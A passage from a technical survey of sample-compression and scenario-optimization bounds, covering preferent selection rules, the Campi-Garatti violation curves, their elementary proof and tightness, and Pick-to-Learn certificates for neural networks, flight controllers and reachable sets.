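Schemes that only add data are less suitable when engineers repeatedly solve similar problems, such as planning a path each time the obstacles move. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, observe that the sample size in such schemes never falls and so ends up larger than necessary. They record N and V for each solution, fit a distribution of V, and use it to choose the next N. They don't need to search for compression sets, and for problems with a fixed number of decisive observations, they prove that N converges to the smallest adequate size. But they need to know V after every round, and estimating it usually takes additional observations that their analysis doesn't count.

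## How stability lowers the price of counting subsets (2020–2026)

If ten of a thousand observations determine the decision, and the engineers learn the number ten only from the data, the union bound over subsets gives a violation level of 7.3%. The wait-and-judge theorem gives 3.8%, but it requires nondegeneracy, which nonconvex problems often violate. A different assumption gives 3.8% for nonconvex problems too, and it concerns the rule that selects the compression set, so the engineers can verify it by examining their own procedure.

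Learning theorists call this assumption *stability*, and Campi and Garatti call it *preference*. A selection rule has it if dropping observations outside the compression set never changes the compression set. That is, if the rule selects T from a sample U, it must also select T from every V with T ⊆ V ⊆ U. So if the rule doesn't select a subset from a sample, it can't select that subset after another observation is added. Campi and Garatti changed the name because "stability" suggests that small changes in the data have small effects, which is a different property.

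The tyre interval has preference, because the lowest and highest temperatures at which the tyre gripped do not change if we drop any of the others. The rule that picked the widest gap in the tangent example does not have preference. A similar rule for temperatures finds the widest gap between neighbouring observations and predicts that no new temperature will fall inside it. With temperatures of 0, 3, 5 and 9 degrees, the widest gap is from 5 to 9, but if we drop the 3, which is outside the compression set, the widest gap is from 0 to 5.

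This difference affects V. For 1000 temperatures drawn uniformly from a fixed range, the average probability that a new temperature falls outside the smallest interval containing the sample is 2/1001, or about 0.2%. The average probability that it falls inside the widest gap is 0.75%. As the sample size N grows, the first average shrinks like 1/N and the second more slowly, like (ln N)/N.

### Testing on whole blocks

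Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that if a preferent procedure retains at most d observations and its decision passes the whole sample, V is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/β))/N. Preference removes the factor of ln N that multiplies d in the older bounds for compression schemes.

A union bound over blocks of observations shows why this is possible. Divide the thousand observations into 20 blocks of 50 before looking at them. The ten retained observations lie in at most ten of the blocks. By preference, the procedure returns the same decision from those ten blocks alone, and the decision passes the 500 observations in the other ten. For any ten blocks chosen in advance, a decision with V > ε does this with probability below (1 − ε)^500. There are C(20,10) = 184,756 ways to choose the blocks, so

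probability that V > ε ≤ 184,756 × (1 − ε)^500.

Setting this equal to 10^-6 gives ε = 5.1%, compared with 6.6% for the subset bound with d = 10. Only half of the observations are now used as a test, but the union bound has far fewer terms, and their number depends on d and the number of blocks, no longer on N. With 40 blocks of 25, ε is 4.5%. For N = 10,000, twenty blocks give 0.5%, compared with 0.9% for the subset bound.

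Bousquet and colleagues used their theorem to answer a question about support vector machines from 1974. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had shown that the average error of these classifiers shrinks at the best possible rate, and had essentially asked whether the same holds with high confidence. Bousquet and colleagues showed that a support vector machine in n dimensions needs a number of observations proportional to (n + ln(1/β))/ε, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In 2016, Hanneke had reached this rate for every family of finite VC dimension, but his algorithm takes a majority vote of many classifiers, so the combined classifier may not belong to the family.

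Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, extended the theorem to compression sets of any size. For support vector machines that separate the data perfectly, they obtained a bound proportional to (r²/γ² + ln(1/β))/N, where r is the largest distance from the origin to an observation and γ is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest observation. This bound doesn't include the dimension or the extra logarithm found in earlier versions. They proved the same bound for a perceptron that cycles through the data until it completes a pass without a mistake.

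Another of their results applies to any method of choosing a classifier from a family, provided that the chosen classifier makes no errors on the sample. Let t be the size of the smallest subset of the sample that rules out the same classifiers as the whole sample. The probability that a new observation falls where the remaining classifiers disagree is at most a constant times (t + ln(1/β))/N. If the family contains a classifier that is always correct, the same bound holds for the V of every remaining classifier.

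Hanneke and Kontorovich also allow failures in the sample. The observed failure rate then differs from V by at most a constant times √((k + ln(1/β))/N), which they show is better than any bound that holds for compression schemes in general. One application is a classifier that goes through the observations in order and keeps one only if it lies farther than a fixed distance from all those already kept. It labels a new point with the majority label in the neighbourhood of the nearest kept observation. The selection is preferent because removing a skipped observation does not change any later choice.

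### When d is known in advance

These results leave the constants unspecified, so they give no percentage for the running case. Berger proved a bound with explicit numbers for procedures in which d observations are always enough:

probability that V > ε ≤ C(N,d) · min (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m,d), with the minimum over m from d to N.

The decision must satisfy every observation, must not depend on their order, and must stay the same when an observation it already satisfies is added. Berger's proof takes the old union bound and adds the probability that a particular set of d observations is the one that determines the decision.

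1. Suppose that exactly one set of d observations reproduces the decision. If several do, Berger enlarges the decision with extra components that single out one of them, which doesn't affect the original decision.
2. Fix d positions, and then fix m positions that include them. By symmetry, each set of d positions within these m is equally likely to determine the decision built from the m observations. The probability for the chosen set is therefore 1/C(m,d).
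3. If the d chosen observations determine the decision from all N, they also determine the decision from the m. That decision passes the other N − m observations, and if its V exceeds ε, it does so with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−m).
4. The probability that a particular set determines a decision with V > ε is therefore at most (1 − ε)^(N−m)/C(m,d). A union bound over the C(N,d) sets gives the result.

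In the running case, the best choice is m = 275, which gives ε = 3.6%. The old argument corresponds to m = d, where the factor 1/C(m,d) equals 1 and doesn't tighten the bound. Raising m to 275 removes 265 of the 990 test observations, but it also lowers the probability that a particular ten of the 275 determine the decision to 1.7 × 10^-18. The lower probability tightens the bound far more than the loss of test observations weakens it. To guarantee ε = 1% with d = 10, the engineers now need about 3,670 observations, while the subset bound requires about 8,900.

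The widest-gap rule shows that the assumption is necessary. For d = 2, N = 1000 and β = 5%, Berger's formula gives 0.77%. The widest gap among 1000 uniformly distributed temperatures exceeds 0.77% of the range in more than a third of samples.

### When only the data reveal k

Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, had already shown that nonconvex problems do not require nondegeneracy, and Berger first found his bound by optimizing the parameters in their proof. In 2023, Campi and Garatti gave the general theorem. They separate the selection of observations from the decision and study the *probability of change of compression*, φ, which is the probability that the compression set changes when we add a new observation to it and apply the selection rule again.

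Their theorem states that, for any preferent rule, φ ≤ ε(k) with probability at least 1 − β. Here k is the size of the compression set found, ε(N) = 1, and for smaller k the level ε(k) is the solution between 0 and 1 of

C(N,k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (β/N) · Σ C(m,k)(1 − ε)^(m−k), summed over m from k to N − 1.

This is almost the wait-and-judge equation, which has N + 1 in place of N and one more term in the sum. In the running case, ε(10) is 3.84%, which to the precision shown is the same as under nondegeneracy. The table compares the bounds for N = 1000 and β = 10^-6. The second and third columns assume the engineers know in advance that at most k observations matter.

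| Retained observations | Subset bound, no preference | Berger | Campi and Garatti, k found afterwards | Convex programs with k variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 19.8% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

With preference, discovering k = 10 afterwards weakens the engineers' guarantee by only 0.2 percentage points, and the lack of convexity weakens it by another 0.4 points.

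A bound on φ is also a bound on V if every new observation on which the decision fails changes the compression set. This holds when the compression set is enough to rebuild the decision and contains every available observation on which the decision fails. Suppose that adding a new observation leaves the compression set unchanged. The decision is then unchanged too, because it can be rebuilt from that set. Since the new observation was available but not selected, the decision does not fail on it. So V is at most φ.

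The argument fails if the decision can't be rebuilt from the compression set. For example, if the limit is the second-largest observed load but the rule selects only the largest, a new load between the two exceeds the limit without changing the compression set, so V can be larger than φ.

V can also be smaller than φ. For example, a new observation may lie on the correct side of a support vector machine's plane but closer to it than any earlier one. Adding this observation changes the classifier, even though the old classifier already labelled it correctly. The bound on V remains valid but is looser than necessary.

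### Failures and lower limits

When a decision fails on part of the sample, Campi and Garatti add the failures to the compression set, as Littlestone and Warmuth did. They prove that the enlarged set is still preferent, so the same curve applies. Here k is the number of observations that are retained, failed or both. If the controller has ten retained observations and fails on five others, the engineers read off ε(15). The table compares this bound with the better of the two bounds from 1986 and 2005, which don't require preference. It again uses N = 1000, ten retained observations and β = 10^-6.

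| Other observations that fail | Best bound without preference | Bound with preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 25.3% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 30.4% | 17.4% |

Campi and Garatti's improvement over Hanneke and Kontorovich also grows with the sample size N. If the failure rate stays constant while the compression set grows like √N, Campi and Garatti's margin above the observed failure rate shrinks like √(ln N)/√N, compared with N^(−1/4) for Hanneke and Kontorovich.

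A lower limit on φ requires two more conditions. First, if several new observations would each leave the compression set unchanged when added alone, adding them together must also leave it unchanged, except with probability zero. Second, no single observation value may have positive probability. The limits on φ are then those Garatti and Campi had derived under nondegeneracy, from 0 to 3.9% in the running case. The lower limit applies to V only if every change of the compression set also means a failure, so it does not cover the support vector machine described above.

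Campi and Garatti show why repeated values are a problem. If all observations are identical and the rule keeps at most 100 copies, then k is 100 with a thousand observations, and the formula would give a lower limit of 5.4% for φ. But φ is zero, because another copy never changes the compression set.

To test the two-sided limits, they drew 1000 points in three dimensions and computed the convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains all the points. The corners of the hull form the compression set, and V is the probability that a new point falls outside the hull. They repeated this many times for a normal distribution and for a uniform distribution in a cube, with β = 10^-3. The two distributions gave quite different values of k and V, but in both cases the values lay between the limits and spread over most of the range between them.

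### An elementary proof

Campi and Garatti proved their theorem with an optimization problem over infinitely many variables. In September 2026, Paccagnan and Tirlea replaced that proof with a short counting argument in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*. Let p(k,m) be the probability that the rule, applied to the first m observations, selects exactly the first k of them and φ exceeds ε(k). These numbers form a triangle with one row for each m from 0 to N and one column for each k.

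1. In each row, Σ C(m,k) p(k,m) ≤ 1. By symmetry, every set of k positions among the m has the same probability as the first k. The rule selects only one set, so the events can't occur together and their probabilities add up to at most 1.
2. In each column, p(k,m+1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) p(k,m). If the rule selects the first k of m + 1 observations, preference implies that it also selects them from the first m. Preference also implies that observation m + 1 would leave the compression set unchanged if we added it to those k alone. This has probability 1 − φ, which is less than 1 − ε(k).
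3. The probability that the bound fails is Σ C(N,k) p(k,N), summed over k from 0 to N − 1. Applying step 2 repeatedly gives p(k,N) ≤ (1 − ε(k))^(N−m) p(k,m) for every m from k to N − 1.
4. Since all these inequalities hold, so does any weighted average of them. Choose the weight of row m so that, after multiplication by C(N,k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−m), it equals (β/N) · C(m,k). The equation that defines ε(k) is exactly the condition that these weights add up to 1.
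5. The probability of failure is therefore at most (β/N) · Σ C(m,k) p(k,m), summed over all k and m with k ≤ m < N. By step 1, each of the N rows contributes at most β/N, and the total is at most β.

The first step assumes that no two observations are identical. Paccagnan and Tirlea remove this assumption by attaching a random number to each observation, which distinguishes identical ones.

The plain union bound uses the same column inequality but goes down to m = k, where the only available limit is p(k,k) ≤ 1. In effect, this treats any ten observations as always determining a bad decision. In rows with larger m, the limit is much lower because the first ten observations are only one of many sets of ten that could determine the decision. The best row depends on k and is roughly m = k/ε(k). Berger can use a single row because he knows d. If k is unknown, averaging over all rows covers every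 possible k, which accounts for the difference between 3.6% and 3.8%.

### Ordered draws that use up all of β

Paccagnan and Tirlea then show by example that no better proof could guarantee a probability of failure below β for the same curve. They draw N numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort them. They keep the smallest if it is at most ε(0), then the second smallest if it is at most ε(1), and so on, stopping at the first number that is too large. The kept numbers form the compression set. In the proof, each threshold is higher by a tiny amount η.

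This rule is preferent because the numbers above the stopping point do not affect the choice of those below it. Suppose it keeps k < N numbers. A new number changes the compression set exactly when it is at most ε(k) + η, so φ equals ε(k) + η, which exceeds the bound by η. The bound holds only if the rule keeps all N numbers, and it is then trivial because ε(N) = 1.

The total probability of failure is therefore the probability that the rule stops early. As η shrinks to zero, this probability approaches β, because the inequalities in the first two steps of the proof become equalities. For example, with two observations and β = 5%, the thresholds are ε(0) = 0.829 and ε(1) = 0.9875. The rule keeps both numbers if both are at most 0.9875, unless both also exceed 0.829. This happens with probability 0.9875² − 0.1586² = 0.95, so the probability of failure is exactly 5%.

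The example is artificial. With a thousand observations and β = 10^-6, the rule keeps the whole sample in all but one in a million cases, much like the controller that memorizes its data. But it satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so a proof that assumes only preference must cover it.

### What "tight" leaves open

The example also shows that we cannot lower the curve at one k and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Suppose we reduce ε(10) slightly, to a value still above ε(9). The ordered-draws rule built with the new thresholds then stops early more often, and the claim fails with probability greater than β.

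A curve can still be lower at some k and higher at others. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, describe a family of such curves, which they found in the proof of the 2023 theorem. Replacing the equal shares β/N in the equation for ε(k) with any nonnegative weights λ₀, …, λ_N that add up to β gives a curve that is valid for every preferent rule. Paccagnan and Tirlea's proof shows why, since its last step only requires the contributions of the rows to add up to β.

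If all the weight is on a single row m, the curve is

ε(k) = 1 − [β · C(m,k)/C(N,k)]^(1/(N−m)) for k ≤ m, and ε(k) = 1 for larger k.

With m = 275, this gives Berger's 3.6% at k = 10, compared with 3.84% for equal weights. Garatti and Campi prove that, for one chosen k, a single row always gives the lowest value their method can reach. They also note that Berger's argument leads to the same formula. The table shows three valid curves for N = 1000 and β = 10^-6.

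| Size k | Equal weights | All weight on m = 275 | All weight on m = 969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| 300 | 38.6% | 100% | 55.5% |

The engineers must choose the weights before they see k. If they expect about ten retained observations but aren't sure, they can put half of β on m = 275 and spread the other half equally. This gives at most 3.7% at k = 10 and 16.3% at k = 100.

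Tightness also refers to all preferent rules together, so knowing more about the procedure, such as an upper limit on k, can justify a lower curve. For d = 10, the best possible bound lies between 3.2% and 3.6%. It can't be lower than 3.2%, because fully supported convex programs are preferent and reach that value exactly. Berger leaves open whether his bound is optimal.

### The rate for large samples

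The curve with m = 969 looks useless, but it belongs to a result about very large samples. For a decision fixed before sampling, the observed failure rate plus a margin of order 1/√N is a valid upper bound on V, and no smaller order is possible in general. Campi and Garatti's curve exceeds k/N by up to a multiple of √(ln N)/√N. In October 2026, Garatti and Campi proved that this logarithm is avoidable. For every preferent rule, with probability at least 1 − β,

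φ ≤ k/N + max(1, 2 ln(1/β))/√N.

The margin is the same for all k, so using the data to construct the decision doesn't reduce the rate at which the decision's violation probability can be estimated from the same data.

Their proof puts all the weight on the row m = N − √N, rounded to a whole number. For N = 1000 this is 969. The ratio C(m,k)/C(N,k) in the formula for a single row is at least (1 − k/m)^(N−m). Taking the root of order N − m therefore gives

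ε(k) ≤ 1 − β^(1/(N−m)) · (1 − k/m).

The factor 1 − k/m contributes approximately k/N. Since N − m is about √N, the factor involving β adds only about ln(1/β)/√N.

This is compatible with the September result because the new curve isn't lower everywhere. With N = 10,000, β = 5% and half the observations in the compression set, the new curve gives 51.7% and the equal-weight curve 51.8%. With the same N and β but an empty compression set, the new curve gives 3.0% and the equal-weight curve less than 0.05%. The new curve reduces the largest margin over all k by giving up much of the advantage of a small compression set.

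The new curve compares less well at high confidence, because its margin grows with ln(1/β), while the other curve's margin grows only with the square root of ln(1/β). At β = 10^-6 and N = 10,000, with half of the observations retained, the new curve gives 56.7% and the other gives 53.0%. With these weights, N would have to be near 10^78 for the new curve to be the lower one at the same β and retained fraction. Garatti and Campi say that equal weights are typically better for samples of moderate size. Dividing β equally between the two sets of weights keeps both properties, since the combined curve is then at most the lower of the two curves computed with β/2.

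The term k/N can't be reduced. In Garatti and Campi's example, a thousand observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule selects all those below 0.1, or the 100 smallest if fewer than 100 are below 0.1. The prediction is that no new observation will fall below 0.1 or the hundredth smallest observation, whichever is higher, so V is always at least 10%. k is exactly 100 whenever at most 100 observations lie below 0.1, which happens at least half the time. A curve with ε(100) below 10% would therefore fail with probability at least one half.

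Garatti and Campi also show that the observed failure rate plus a margin of order 1/√N is enough to bound V if the number of retained observations that didn't fail grows no faster than √N on average. Convex hulls of random points can meet or fail this condition, and their observed failure rate is always zero because they contain every sampled point. For points drawn uniformly from a disk, the number of corners grows like N^(1/3), so the condition holds. In a four-dimensional ball it grows like N^(3/5), so the condition fails, and V shrinks only like N^(−2/5), more slowly than the margin. If all the points lie on a circle, every point is a corner and almost every new point falls outside the hull, so V is 1. The observed failure rate is still zero, but k/N is also 1, which correctly indicates the high risk.

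## Pick-to-Learn: certificates for neural networks and learned controllers (2023–2026)

The bounds for preferent rules are useful only if the compression set is small, and neural networks usually don't have a small one. Engineers train a network by gradient descent, which changes its weights in small steps to reduce its errors on the data, and every observation influences those steps. If the engineers drop one of their thousand observations and retrain the braking network, they get slightly different weights, so only the whole sample reproduces the controller. Then k = N and the bound is 1, as for a controller that memorizes its data, even if the network brakes well on new roads.

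*Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) mentions one earlier exception. In 2020, Snyder and Vishwanath rewrote a particular kind of two-layer network so that it had support vectors, which served as its compression set. *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) presents a method that works for any learning procedure. The method leaves the procedure unchanged and controls which observations it receives.

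### The algorithm

Before running Pick-to-Learn, the engineers choose a requirement, an initial decision and a score that ranks observations by how badly a decision performs on them. For the braking controller, the score can be the robustness margin, with the lowest margin ranked worst.

1. Start with the initial decision and an empty training subset.
2. Test the current decision on every observation outside the training subset. If it passes all of them, stop.
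3. Otherwise, move the observation with the worst score into the training subset.
4. Retrain on the training subset and go back to step 2.

The final training subset is the compression set, and its size k determines the violation level ε(k) through Campi and Garatti's theorem for preferent rules. If the algorithm stops after picking ten of a thousand observations, the engineers can claim ε = 3.8% at β = 10^-6, however many weights the network has. The 2023 paper used the upper end of the two-sided limits instead, which gives 3.9%.

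Suppose the data are eight temperatures: 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 14 degrees. The learner averages the temperatures it receives and predicts that a new one will be within 5 degrees of the average. The average of all eight is 6.25, and removing any one of them changes it, so ordinary training gives k = 8 and a bound of 1. Pick-to-Learn starts from an interval guessed in advance, such as 3 to 13 degrees, and ranks temperatures by how far they fall outside the current interval.

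| Training subset | Interval | Other temperatures outside it | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 3 to 13 | 0, 1, 14 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 to 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 | 14 |
| 0, 14 | 2 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 14, 1 | 0 to 10 | none | stop |

Three temperatures are now enough to reproduce the interval. With eight observations, the bound is 81% even at β = 5%. With a thousand observations and three picks, the bound would be 2.5% at β = 10^-6. The final interval misses 14 degrees, but the theorem still applies because 14 is in the training subset and is already counted in k.

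### Why the training subset is preferent

In each round, Pick-to-Learn selects the worst of the remaining observations. If we remove an observation that it never selects, the worst one is still there, so the algorithm selects it again and retraining gives the same decision. The same holds in every later round. The final decision passes all the remaining observations, so the algorithm stops with the same subset, as preference requires.

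Paccagnan and colleagues also show that every new observation on which the decision fails changes the compression set, so the bound on φ (the probability of such a change) also applies to V. If the algorithm is rerun on the final subset plus a new observation and never picks the new one, it repeats the earlier rounds and reaches the same decision, with only the new observation left to test. It stops there only if the decision passes that observation, so if the decision fails, the algorithm must pick the new observation, which changes the compression set.

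As with the support vector machine, φ can be larger than V. In the temperature example, 0.5 degrees lies inside the final interval, but in the third round the algorithm would pick it instead of 1 degree because it is farther outside the interval from 2 to 12.

The proof requires that the same training subset, picked in the same order, always gives the same decision. If training involves random choices, such as the initial weights or which nodes to switch off at each step, the engineers should fix the random seed in advance. The proof allows the decision to depend on the order of the picks, so each round can start from the previous round's network instead of training a new one.

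The engineers also need a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally bad observations. Paccagnan and colleagues order tied images by their stored bits. A rule that took the middle one of three tied observations would violate preference, because dropping one of the other two could change the pick. Finally, the initial decision can't come from the observations counted in N, so engineers who use some of their data to train it in advance have to subtract those observations.

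### Handwritten digits and a noisy curve

In 2023, Paccagnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, by training a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The network had three hidden layers of 600 nodes and about 1.2 million weights. The team trained it separately on 60 sets of 1000 images and measured the actual error on 10,000 others. They compared the algorithm with a held-out test set and with PAC-Bayes, which certifies a randomized network based on how far training moves it from a starting distribution. The table gives averages at β = 3.5%, using the best division of the data for each method.

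| Method | Certified error | Error on new images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

The test set gave the lowest certified error in a twenty-fourth of the time Pick-to-Learn took, so it was the better choice for someone who only wanted a certificate. Pick-to-Learn produced a more accurate network. Its error on new images matched that of ordinary training on all 1000 images, which would leave no test data, and did not change with the number of images used to train the initial network. Paccagnan and colleagues tried many training settings for the comparison methods and kept the best bound without reducing β to account for the search, which favours those methods.

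The best Pick-to-Learn results used 500 images to train the initial network, leaving N = 500. Under the formula, a bound of 14.3% implies about 47 picks. For k = 47 and N = 500, the two-sided limits on φ are 5.6% and 14.3%, so much of the gap between the certified and actual errors may come from the small sample. Paccagnan and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the difference between φ and V.

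Their second experiment fitted a curve to 200 noisy points, using a network with six hidden nodes. A prediction failed if it was off by more than 0.1. Over 100 datasets at β = 3.5%, Pick-to-Learn certified an average failure rate of 17.2%, and the actual rate was 6.4%. Using a test set instead gave a certified rate of 25.0% and an actual rate of 17.3%. Since the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, even the true curve would fail on 4.6% of new points, so the Pick-to-Learn network was close to the best possible. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ so much partly because gradient descent doesn't directly optimize for keeping errors below 0.1, while Pick-to-Learn keeps selecting points whose errors exceed this limit.

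Pick-to-Learn was also run on support vector machines, which already have compression sets. In every trial, it returned the same classifier as ordinary training. The subset it selected for training often contained all the support vectors plus a few observations from the first rounds, when the classifier was still poor. In other cases, the subset contained only some of the support vectors, and other observations made up for the missing ones.

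### Repeated training and noisy data

Pick-to-Learn trains once per pick, at first on very small subsets, whereas the greedy search for a compression set trains once for every observation in the sample. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* that a network that starts from the previous round's weights may need only a few steps of gradient descent. The engineers can also add several of the worst observations per round without changing the formula for the bound. This saves time but may produce a larger subset, because some of the added observations might have passed after one more round of training.

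Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, credit Marks and Paccagnan with extending Pick-to-Learn to Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty. Bayesian models of this kind can be updated with one more observation without a complete redesign.

The extra computation makes most sense when data are expensive. One example in the 2023 paper is testing spacesuits by bombarding them with particles, where a single measurement can be costly. If the engineers can easily record another thousand roads, they may prefer to train once and use the new roads as a test set.

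Noise is a more basic limitation because more computation doesn't remove it. When the algorithm stops, the decision passes every observation outside the training subset, so k is at least the number of failures in the whole sample. If even the best possible network fails on 5% of observations, about 50 observations in a sample of a thousand will usually end up in the training subset, whether or not the network learns to fit them. With k = 50, the bound is 9.8% at β = 10^-6. More data can bring the bound closer to 5%, but k keeps growing in proportion to N.

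### Stopping early

The 2025 version of the algorithm can stop before every remaining observation passes, for example after a fixed number of picks. Stopping early avoids further training to fit outliers, but each remaining observation that fails still counts towards k, as for other preferent rules.

Engineers can also run the algorithm through the whole sample, compute a bound after every pick and choose the best decision afterwards. By the union bound, the probability that any of these bounds fails is at most N times the β used for each. To keep this total at 10^-6 with a thousand observations, they would set β to 10^-9. The bound for k = 10 then rises from 3.8% to 4.7%.

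The same idea lets engineers certify a property they did not consider during the design. They leave the decision unchanged, count the unselected observations that violate the new property, and add this number to the original k. To bound how often a cost exceeds each of several limits, they can repeat this for each limit and divide β among them.

### A flight controller and a reachable set

*Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a deliberately simple example in which an aircraft has to fly between two points in uncertain crosswinds and stay out of a zone with poor radio connectivity. At each instant, the controller plans 20 steps ahead and carries out only the first. Two settings determine the position of an imaginary line that attracts the aircraft and the strength of the attraction. The learning procedure chooses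 the settings that give the shortest average flight while keeping the aircraft out of the zone under every wind in the training subset.

Campi and Garatti simulated 400 winds. At first the attraction was switched off, and some of the winds pushed the aircraft into the zone. The algorithm picked the worst of these and retuned the controller. Only one of the other 399 winds then caused a failure. The algorithm retuned the controller on both winds, and the aircraft avoided the zone under the remaining 398. With k = 2 and N = 400, the probability of entering the zone is at most 4.8% at β = 10^-5. A controller fixed in advance that passed all 400 winds would have a bound of 2.8%.

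The controller plans as if there were no wind. Engineers often allow for disturbances by adding safety margins to the planning problem, but here the tuning allows for them by checking complete flights. The bound holds even if the tuning finds only approximately optimal settings, so Campi and Garatti could use a standard search tool. If they later imposed a stricter limit that eight of the other 398 flights violated, k would be 10 and the bound 8.6%.

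Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues apply the method to reachability analysis, which determines what states a system may be in at a given time. They simulate the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test case, from random starting states, and use 2000 final states to construct a region that should contain most new ones. The learner fits a polynomial whose values tend to be low where the states are dense, and sets the region's boundary at the polynomial's highest value on the training data. Every training state influences the polynomial, so the learner on its own has no small compression set.

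They used 200 states to construct an initial region and ran Pick-to-Learn on the other 1800. Over 20,000 repetitions at β = 1%, the average bound on the probability of a new state falling outside the region was 3.4%, which corresponds to about 36 picks. They compared Pick-to-Learn with a test-set method and with conformal prediction, which sets the boundary using held-out data. Both of these methods could use any of nine ways to divide the data. Among regions with certificates of about the same strength, a typical Pick-to-Learn region had an area of 0.362, compared with 0.406 for the test-set method and 0.410 for conformal prediction. The Pick-to-Learn regions also missed fewer new states on average.

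The 2025 paper also covers optimal control, controllers for complex missions, and systems with uncertain parameters. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) combines the algorithm with covariance steering, which controls both the average and the spread of a system's state.

### Losses that are not just pass or fail

The theorem for preferent rules applies only to counts of failures, but learning theorists often want to bound an average loss, such as the size of a prediction error or the cross-entropy, which penalizes a classifier for giving a low probability to the correct label. To bound these losses, Bazinet and colleagues return to the union bound over subsets, replace the number of failures with the average loss on the unselected observations, and give larger subsets smaller shares of β.

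For losses between 0 and 1, let q be the average loss on the unselected observations and p the expected loss. With probability at least 1 − β,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ [ln C(N,k) + ln(2√(N − k)) + ln(π²(k + 1)²/6) + ln(1/β)]/(N − k).

The left-hand side measures how far p is from q, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is the bound. For N = 1000, k = 10 and β = 10^-6, the right-hand side is 0.078. The bound is 7.5% if the average observed loss is zero, and 18.2% if it is 5%.

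If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the new inequality's 18.2% compares with 25.3% under the 2005 bound and 11.1% under the bound for preferent rules. The new inequality improves on the older union bounds, but it doesn't use preference, so counting all the subsets still loosens it. The preferent bound with Pick-to-Learn is the better choice for engineers who only need a failure rate.

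The formula contains no term for the number of weights, so large and small networks with the same q and k get the same bound. Bazinet and colleagues apply their bounds to networks that classify images and text, including the language model DistilBERT, and to forests of decision trees. They also prove a version for unbounded losses, which requires an assumption about how often very large losses occur.

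Comeau and colleagues use these results for *continual learning*, in which a network learns a series of tasks and can't keep all the earlier data. Such networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so researchers often store some old observations in a buffer and train on them again. Comeau and colleagues' method fills the buffer with observations that Pick-to-Learn did not select. While the network learns a new task, Pick-to-Learn can select observations from both the buffer and the new data. It gives old observations extra weight because the buffer holds relatively few.

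After each task, the method computes bounds on the network's expected loss that hold simultaneously for all tasks so far. In tests on ten successive tasks from CIFAR100, a 100-class image dataset, the bounds were informative and followed the general trend of the actual errors. Forgetting was about as low as with several standard methods that provide no guarantee.

### Choosing observations before seeing their labels

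Pick-to-Learn tests the current decision on every remaining observation, so it needs the correct answer for each one. Getting these answers takes a lot of work if each one requires a long simulation or an experiment. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) use estimated errors to pick from a pool of unlabelled observations. They obtain the correct answer only for the observation they pick, then retrain and estimate the errors again.

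The estimate may be too low for an observation that the model gets wrong. Adding a correction to the estimate limits how often this happens. The correction comes from conformal prediction on a separate calibration set of labelled observations. The bound is then ε(k) + α + τ, where α is the error rate that the correction allows and τ accounts for the limited size of the calibration set. The probability that the bound fails is the sum of the failure probabilities for the two steps.

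The task in a simulated race between two drones was to learn which starting states let one drone overtake the other safely and reach a gate. A neural network supplied the initial model. When two of the twelve state variables could vary, the bound was about 10%, of which α and τ accounted for 8 percentage points. When four could vary, it was 21%, of which α and τ accounted for 20 points. One existing method gave 5% in every case, and another gave between 0.3% and 1.5% when tuned for the tightest bound, although this took the most samples. These methods bound only the probability that a state in the final set is unsafe, whereas the new bound also covers safe states that the model wrongly excludes.

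The method of Deglurkar and colleagues usually needed fewer labelled states and struck a better balance between the two kinds of error. They counted runs of more than 70 rounds as failures and compared the methods only on successful runs. To save samples, they also reused one calibration set in every round. The states in that set therefore influence which observations the algorithm picks, and so the final model. Conformal prediction requires them to be independent of the model. Deglurkar and colleagues consider the dependence weak and cite their experiments as evidence.

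## Robustness certificates from sampled conditions (2019–2026)

What a certificate means depends on what engineers choose to count as an observation. For the braking controller, an observation was a combination of road, car and speed. In other applications, engineers sample noise patterns, whole environments, states of a moving system, or models of the plant (the system that a controller steers). In most of these applications, they fix the decision before drawing the certifying sample, or use that sample to adjust only a few variables, so the simplest bounds are enough.

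| What engineers draw | Robustness value | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on one image | Smallest lead of the correct class over the others | Noise that leaves a smaller lead |
| Environments for a policy | Lowest performance certified in the sample | An environment where the policy performs worse |
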